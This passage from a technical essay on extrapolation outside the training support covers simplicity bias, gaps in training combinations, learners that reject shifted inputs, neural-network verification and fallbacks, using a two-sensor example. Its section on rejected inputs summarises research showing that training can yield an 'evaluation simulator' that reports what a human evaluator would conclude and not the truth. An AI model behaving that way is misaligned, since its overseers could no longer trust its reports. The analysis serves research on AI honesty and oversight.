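ResNet-101 gained most clearly under shift, but increasing the bias further removed most of that gain. ResNet-50 barely changed under shift. The vision transformer improved by the same amount whether the bias became weaker or stronger, so some of these differences may be noise.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller but more consistent gains. The method blends one training image gradually into another and fits a polynomial to the network's outputs along the way. It then penalises each coefficient in proportion to the degree of its term. On five shifted versions of a standard image test, average accuracy rose from 44.0% to 45.3% for one network and from 53.7% to 55.3% for another. Agents trained with the penalty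 also did better on new levels of three video games and learned faster in a fourth.

These results are compatible with those of Teney and colleagues. The simplicity bias helps when the intended function is simpler than the others that fit the training data, and harms when one of the others is simpler. In photographs of animals, a network can go wrong by relying on fine detail that doesn't carry over to new conditions, so favouring simpler functions can help. In the images with two halves, the digit is the simpler cue, so a network that should use the photograph needs to be pushed towards more complex functions.

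The same change can even help and harm a single network. When Chang and colleagues strengthened the simplicity bias of ResNet-50 on a different set of images, its accuracy on one shifted test set rose from 90.2% to 92.3%, but its accuracy against an attack that makes tiny pixel changes designed to mislead it fell from 41.2% to 26.6%. They suggest that resisting such attacks takes a more complex boundary between the classes.

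On the two sensors, the penalty of Zhang and colleagues would favour the wrong function. Along the straight path from (+1, −1) to (−1, +1), the true function, x1·x2, rises from −1 to 0 in the middle and falls back to −1, while the wrong one, x1 + x2 − 1, stays at −1. The penalty on this path is 1 for the true function and 0 for the wrong one. The two functions are identical on the other two paths between training inputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure, where simpler features are easier to exploit but less desirable.

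Weakening the simplicity bias does not reliably select the right function either, because it makes many complex functions more likely and only one of them is correct. For example, a higher learning rate increased leakage on the two sensors, but never enough to correct the sign.

A developer choosing the strength of the bias must therefore assume something about the intended function or measure the effect on labelled data from the new conditions. Accuracy on familiar data is an unreliable guide. In the wildlife experiment, the first increase in the bias raised ResNet-50's score by 3.7 points under familiar conditions but lowered it by 0.4 points under shifted ones.

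## What to verify before trusting a model on unseen inputs

We can justify trusting a model outside its training support in two ways. One is to assume something about the correct function, give reasons for the assumption, and show that the learner satisfies it. The other is to prove directly what the trained model outputs on those inputs. A proof also needs a criterion for correctness, but the criterion doesn't have to fully specify the right answers.

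The training data cannot supply the assumption. Take inputs of n bits, with at most r of them equal to −1 in training. There are as many such inputs as there are products of at most r bits, because both numbers count the ways to choose at most r of the n bits. Any labels whatever on these inputs therefore fit exactly one function of degree at most r. For three bits and r = 1, there are four inputs and four coefficients:

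| Label with no −1 | Label if only x1 = −1 | Label if only x2 = −1 | Label if only x3 = −1 | Function of degree at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | x2 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 − x1 − x2 |

The labels in the first row come from parity, which has degree 3, and those in the last row could come from coin flips. With 15 bits and r = 6, there are 9,949 inputs and 9,949 coefficients, so a function of degree at most 6 can fit any labels, even random ones. No labels on these inputs could refute the claim that the target has degree at most 6, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it.

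### 1. Which situations are missing from training?

A description of how the data were produced, with counts of the combinations of values that occur, is good evidence of whether the training data covers the new inputs. The range of each variable alone is not enough. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, trained models on 11,856 measurements of cancer cells, each exposed to one of 38 drugs, and tested the models on 358,560 measurements of cells exposed to two drugs at once. Checking each drug separately would find all 38 in the training data, even though none of the tested combinations occur there.

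Counting pairs is better. Fifteen bits form 105 pairs with four patterns each, so 420 counts are enough to reveal that two sensors never both read −1. But counting pairs can also miss a gap. In the earlier example where x0·x1·x2 is always +1 in training, every pair of bits takes all four patterns, yet half of the inputs are missing, and the min-degree interpolant is wrong on all of those. Counting triples would catch this, but fifteen bits would need 3,640 counts. Larger groups soon become impractical, so the developer has to choose a maximum size based on which interactions seem likely to matter.

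A zero count may also be a coincidence. If the bits are independent and evenly split, the chance that 1,000 examples miss a particular two-bit pattern is about 10^−125, so a missing pair means that something in the process that generates the data prevents it. For a particular ten-bit pattern the chance is 38%, so its absence could easily be due to chance.

For photographs and text, this check remains incomplete because nobody has the full list of variables to count.

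### 2. Why should the right function be simple for this learner?

"Simple" has to mean simple by the measure the learner follows, and the reason to expect the correct function to be simple has to come from knowledge of how the data arises. Researchers have worked out a few cases where this knowledge is enough.

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, assume that two hidden causes produce each image. An invariant cause, such as the kind of animal, determines the label, and a changing cause, such as the camera angle or the background, doesn't affect it. A new image may have an unfamiliar value of the changing cause, but its invariant cause must have a value that occurred in training.

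If the changing cause can affect every pixel, as a camera angle does, the new value must not be too far from the training values. The largest distance allowed is

D / (2J),

where D is the smallest gap between images of the right class and images of any other class at the edge of the training support, and J is the most that an image can change per unit of change in the hidden causes. With invented numbers, suppose that cats and dogs are at least 10 units apart and that one degree of rotation changes an image by at most 0.25 units. The limit is then 10 / 0.5 = 20 degrees. Within that limit, a rotated cat has moved at most 5 units, less than it would take for a dog rotated by a smaller angle to produce the same image. The proof also needs a finite number of classes and a smooth, invertible link between causes and images.

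If the changing cause affects only some of the pixels, as a background does, unseen inputs can be any distance from the training data. For example, a model could recognise a cow on the moon. The unaffected pixels must still be enough to identify the class, which they aren't if, say, damage to the top stroke of a 7 makes it look like a 1. They must also depend on one another strongly enough for the learner to identify them.

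Kong and colleagues tested this on artificial two-class data, using a method that adjusts to each new input. It classified 69% to 78% of the new inputs correctly, compared with 45% to 59% for a model trained only on the original data. The method was still wrong about a quarter of the time, even though the data were generated to follow the theory. On real data, someone must also justify the assumption that whatever is new doesn't affect the label, which the training data cannot confirm.

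Learning many related tasks can give a different reason to trust a model on unseen inputs. Degree depends on the choice of inputs, so a learner that prefers low degree does better if it works with the right variables. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) studied when such a learner would find those variables. In their setup, an invertible function scrambles hidden bits to generate the data, and the learner minimises the total degree of everything it computes.

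With a single task, computing the answer directly is never more complex than recovering the hidden bits first. With many tasks, the learner can recover the bits once and then use a simpler function for each task. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove that as the number of tasks grows to infinity, the simplest solution recovers every hidden bit, up to its sign and position in the list. This holds only if functions of low degree in the hidden bits are more likely to be tasks. If every function is equally likely, all representations of the data lead to equally complex solutions on average, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favour the true variables.

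The theorem also requires that some tasks consist of outputting one of the hidden bits, though Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this is often unnecessary. A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes every combination of hidden bits occurs in training. The result therefore supports the idea that broad earlier training can give a model good variables, but it does not show that the model will correctly handle combinations of those variables that are missing from training. The transformer in the sensor task received both true variables as inputs and still learned the wrong function.

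Which functions count as simple for a network can also depend on its components. Because ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the ReLUs in each layer with units that square their input or leave it unchanged, which greatly improved the extrapolation of polynomials. The same idea lowered a transformer's error in predicting the motion of thrown and colliding objects with new speeds and sizes, although both versions of the transformer had almost no training error. Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer doesn't need to know in advance which units suit the task, because the network's bias toward simple functions can select them from a mixture.

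In the drug experiments, the predictions depend heavily on what one assumes about the right function. Suppose the typical response to two doses is e^(x1 + x2). The formula e^x1 + e^x2 − 1 gives the same values whenever one dose is zero, but at x1 = x2 = 1 it gives 4.4 instead of 7.4. Šola and colleagues' method, DExtrI, tells such formulas apart by the random variation in the measurements. Noise that enters before the exponential, as in e^(x1 + x2 + noise), makes the measurements spread out as the dose rises, while noise that enters afterwards leaves the spread unchanged. Under further conditions on the shapes of the curves, they prove that single-drug data with the first kind of noise determine the response to every combination within the tested dose ranges.

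They compared the method with a neural network that only adds up separate effects and with an ordinary neural network. These are the mean squared errors on drug combinations, in units where the training responses have a variance of 1:

| Collection | DExtrI | Additive network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil (38 drugs) | 1.05 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC (101 drugs) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

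On ALMANAC, the additive network did better, even though it cannot represent interactions between drugs. The errors are also large, since an error of 1 equals the variance of the training responses. Šola and colleagues add that their networks do not enforce all the theorem's conditions. So even if the assumption about the drugs is correct, the developer still needs evidence that the learner satisfies it, for instance from tests on distinguishing inputs and comparisons across random seeds.

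### 3. Have the inputs in use left the training support?

A model can be safe to use without being right everywhere if something stops it from answering where it may be wrong. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a formal guarantee. The learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the conditions of use. It must either reject the batch or accept it and return a classifier. For a chosen error level ε and failure probability δ, it has to meet two requirements:

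- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of the inputs in use.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs in use have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects. Soundness holds no matter how strange the deployment inputs are, but it assumes the correct function belongs to a class chosen in advance, such as halfspaces, which separate the two labels with a flat boundary.

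One algorithm takes every product of up to k variables and compares its average in the training data with its average in the new batch. It rejects the batch if any of these averages differ too much, and otherwise fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data. Another algorithm finds the region where the halfspaces that remain plausible after training disagree. It then counts the new inputs in that region, which are in effect the distinguishing inputs, and accepts the batch only if there are few.

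The guarantee does not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. A learner may reject a batch of only familiar inputs in new proportions, even if every interpolant would classify them all correctly. It may also accept a batch where the classifier misclassifies every input of some rare kind, as long as these inputs make up less than ε of the total.

The guarantee weakens if no function in the class is always right. The error after acceptance can then grow with λ, the smallest sum of training error and error in use that any single function in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that one generally cannot estimate λ without labels from the conditions of use. A small λ is therefore another assumption about the target that the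 second check has to justify.

The usual guarantee limits the error in use to λ plus the best possible training error, plus ε. If nothing shifts and the best function in the class is wrong 5% of the time, then λ is 10% and the limit is 15%. Stavropoulos gives a new condition that removes the training term and lowers the limit to 10%. A learner can check this condition without labels for the data it meets in use.

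The other obstacle is computation time. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to networks with numerical outputs. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth S-shaped units, the running time grows only polynomially if the training inputs are bounded and meet a further condition. For deeper networks with general activations, the bound on the running time grows exponentially with the number of units in the first hidden layer, which makes the method impractical for large models.

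A deployed system often has to decide about one input at a time instead of a batch. In *PQ learning*, the learner returns a classifier and a selector that rejects individual inputs. The selector may reject at most a share ε of training inputs, and at most a share ε of deployment inputs may be both accepted and misclassified. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient algorithm for rejecting batches can be turned into one for rejecting single inputs. Their method repeatedly splits the inputs into regions until each region either passes the batch test or contains almost only training inputs or almost only deployment inputs.

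The same result means that, without assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting batches is as hard as rejecting single inputs. For halfspaces, this is at least as hard as a problem in learning theory that was still open when the paper appeared. Klivans and colleagues also show that the learner can avoid this difficulty for halfspaces if it is allowed to request labels for inputs it chooses from the support of the training distribution before it sees the batch.

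### 4. What does the learned function do everywhere?

The most direct check is to run the model on every possible input. This is quick for 15-bit inputs and takes roughly 13 days for 40-bit inputs at a million runs per second, but it is impossible even for small black-and-white images.

Formal verification can cover a whole region at once. The user specifies a range of inputs and a property that the outputs must have, and a program either proves that the property holds throughout the range or finds a counterexample. It may also run out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest between thirteen such programs on 3,618 problems. The networks varied enormously in size:

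| Network | Parameters | Effective number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

The contest included networks of these sizes, but that does not mean any program proved the property in question for each one. The properties matter as much as the sizes. For the vision transformers, which have only two or three layers, programs had to prove that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range leaves the classification of a given image unchanged. Such a proof covers a vast number of untested images, but all of them are nearly identical to an image whose label is known, so it gives no information about images taken from a new camera angle.

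Other properties cover a wider range of inputs. For networks that estimate how many results a database query will return, some of the problems involve proving that a larger input always gives a larger output. A developer can require this without knowing the correct output for any particular query. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that predict how long aircraft components will last, because makers of safety-critical aircraft functions must convince certification authorities that a model has no unintended behaviour.

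Proofs can also be wrong because verification programs contain bugs. Many of these programs also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. The contest deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. Building a verifier has become easier. The program that came second was written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

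In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of K numbers. They devised 102 proof strategies and applied them to models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of how the model worked, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small errors with no recognisable structure add up, and a short proof has to allow for the worst case of all of them.

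Formal verification is much more limited for language models. Researchers often interpret a layer by training a stand-in whose internal features are easier to label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used formal verification to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the real layer when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model. For the small language model GPT-2, the possible difference grew in later layers.

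Specially training the stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 reduced the proven bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features on a sentence could be proven to remain among the strongest after the replacements. GPT-2 itself is probably part of the reason, since its next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. An explanation that looks convincing on familiar sentences is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

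### 5. What happens to a rejected input?

When a monitor rejects an input, the system relies on a fallback, such as a person, a simpler program or a safe default action. The developer needs to know how often this will happen and how well the fallback performs on the rejected inputs.

PQ learning limits how often the selector rejects training inputs, but the selector may reject every input in use if conditions differ enough from those in training. A fallback that can handle 1% of the traffic may then have to handle all of it. Testing the fallback on ordinary inputs is not enough, because the selector is designed to reject unusual ones. A second model trained on the same data is a particularly poor fallback, because it may well make the same mistakes.

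A human fallback works only if the person can tell what the right answer is. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study questions where the person cannot. Eliciting latent knowledge means training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts its developers can't observe. In one example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. All the training labels are right, so "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" both fit them perfectly. The two rules give different answers on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot.

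They prove that training may return a model that follows the second rule, which they call an *evaluation simulator*, even if the feedback in training is always correct. The June 2026 result rests on these assumptions:

- The feedback reflects the evaluator's best guess and can depend only on what the evaluator observes.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions.
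- The developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.
- The training method is indifferent between all models that perform optimally in the training conditions, so it may return any of them.

The last assumption is crucial, and it does not hold in real training, which favours simpler functions. The theorem therefore shows that correct feedback alone does not guarantee an honest model, but not that dishonest models are likely. If honest reporting were reliably the simpler rule for the learner, training might find it, but nobody has shown that it is. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, which would go beyond the purely behavioural training their result covers.

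A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, then every model that is optimal for this feedback under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. Good performance alone is not enough for this conclusion, because a model that fits the feedback only approximately may still learn the intended rule.

### The two sensors, check by check

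Suppose the sensor system has the usual thirteen irrelevant bits, and that in use the machine is off in 5% of cases, which is when both sensors read −1.

**Missing situations.** Each sensor takes both values in training, so checking variables one at a time reveals no gap. Counting all 420 two-bit patterns shows that one is missing. This matters only if the machine is ever off while the model is running, and someone who knows the machine can say whether that happens.

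**Reasons for simplicity.** The formula x1 + x2 − 1 fits all 24,576 inputs in the training support, although functions of degree 1 have only 16 adjustable coefficients here. Unlike in the bounded-length example, the data could have refuted the claim that the target has degree 1. They did not, but the claim is still false. The conditions of Kong and colleagues do not help if either sensor is the changing cause, because flipping either reading changes the correct label. The system's purpose does help. If the system exists to report whether the sensors agree, reversing both readings cannot change the answer, and this symmetry determines the missing output.

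**Inputs outside the support.** A selector that rejects an input whenever both sensors read −1 never rejects a training input and leaves only inputs on which the model is right. A more sophisticated test can do worse. If the developer assumes that the right function is a halfspace and flags inputs on which the plausible halfspaces disagree, the test would not flag the fourth row, because every halfspace that fits the three familiar rows outputs −1 there. The model would then be wrong on 5% of inputs in use. This does not contradict the theory, because the best halfspace has no training error and a 5% error in use, so λ is 5%. But the developer cannot know the value of λ without a label for the fourth row.

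**Behaviour on all inputs.** The developer can easily run the network on all 32,768 inputs and would find an output near −3 on the 8,192 inputs where both sensors read −1. Checking that every output is +1 or −1 would reveal the error, unless the system reports only the sign. Checking that the answer stays the same when both readings are reversed would reveal it in either case. If the developer then retrains the network and finds the right answer on all 32,768 inputs, this network is correct regardless of the learner's simplicity bias. With 60-bit inputs, there would be too many to test, and the developer would need a proof or a justified assumption.

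**Rejected inputs.** The fallback will receive about one input in twenty. Repeating the last answer or defaulting to "disagree" would often be wrong. A short rule that outputs +1 when both sensors read −1 is always right, but the developer can write it only because they already know the answer missing from the training data.
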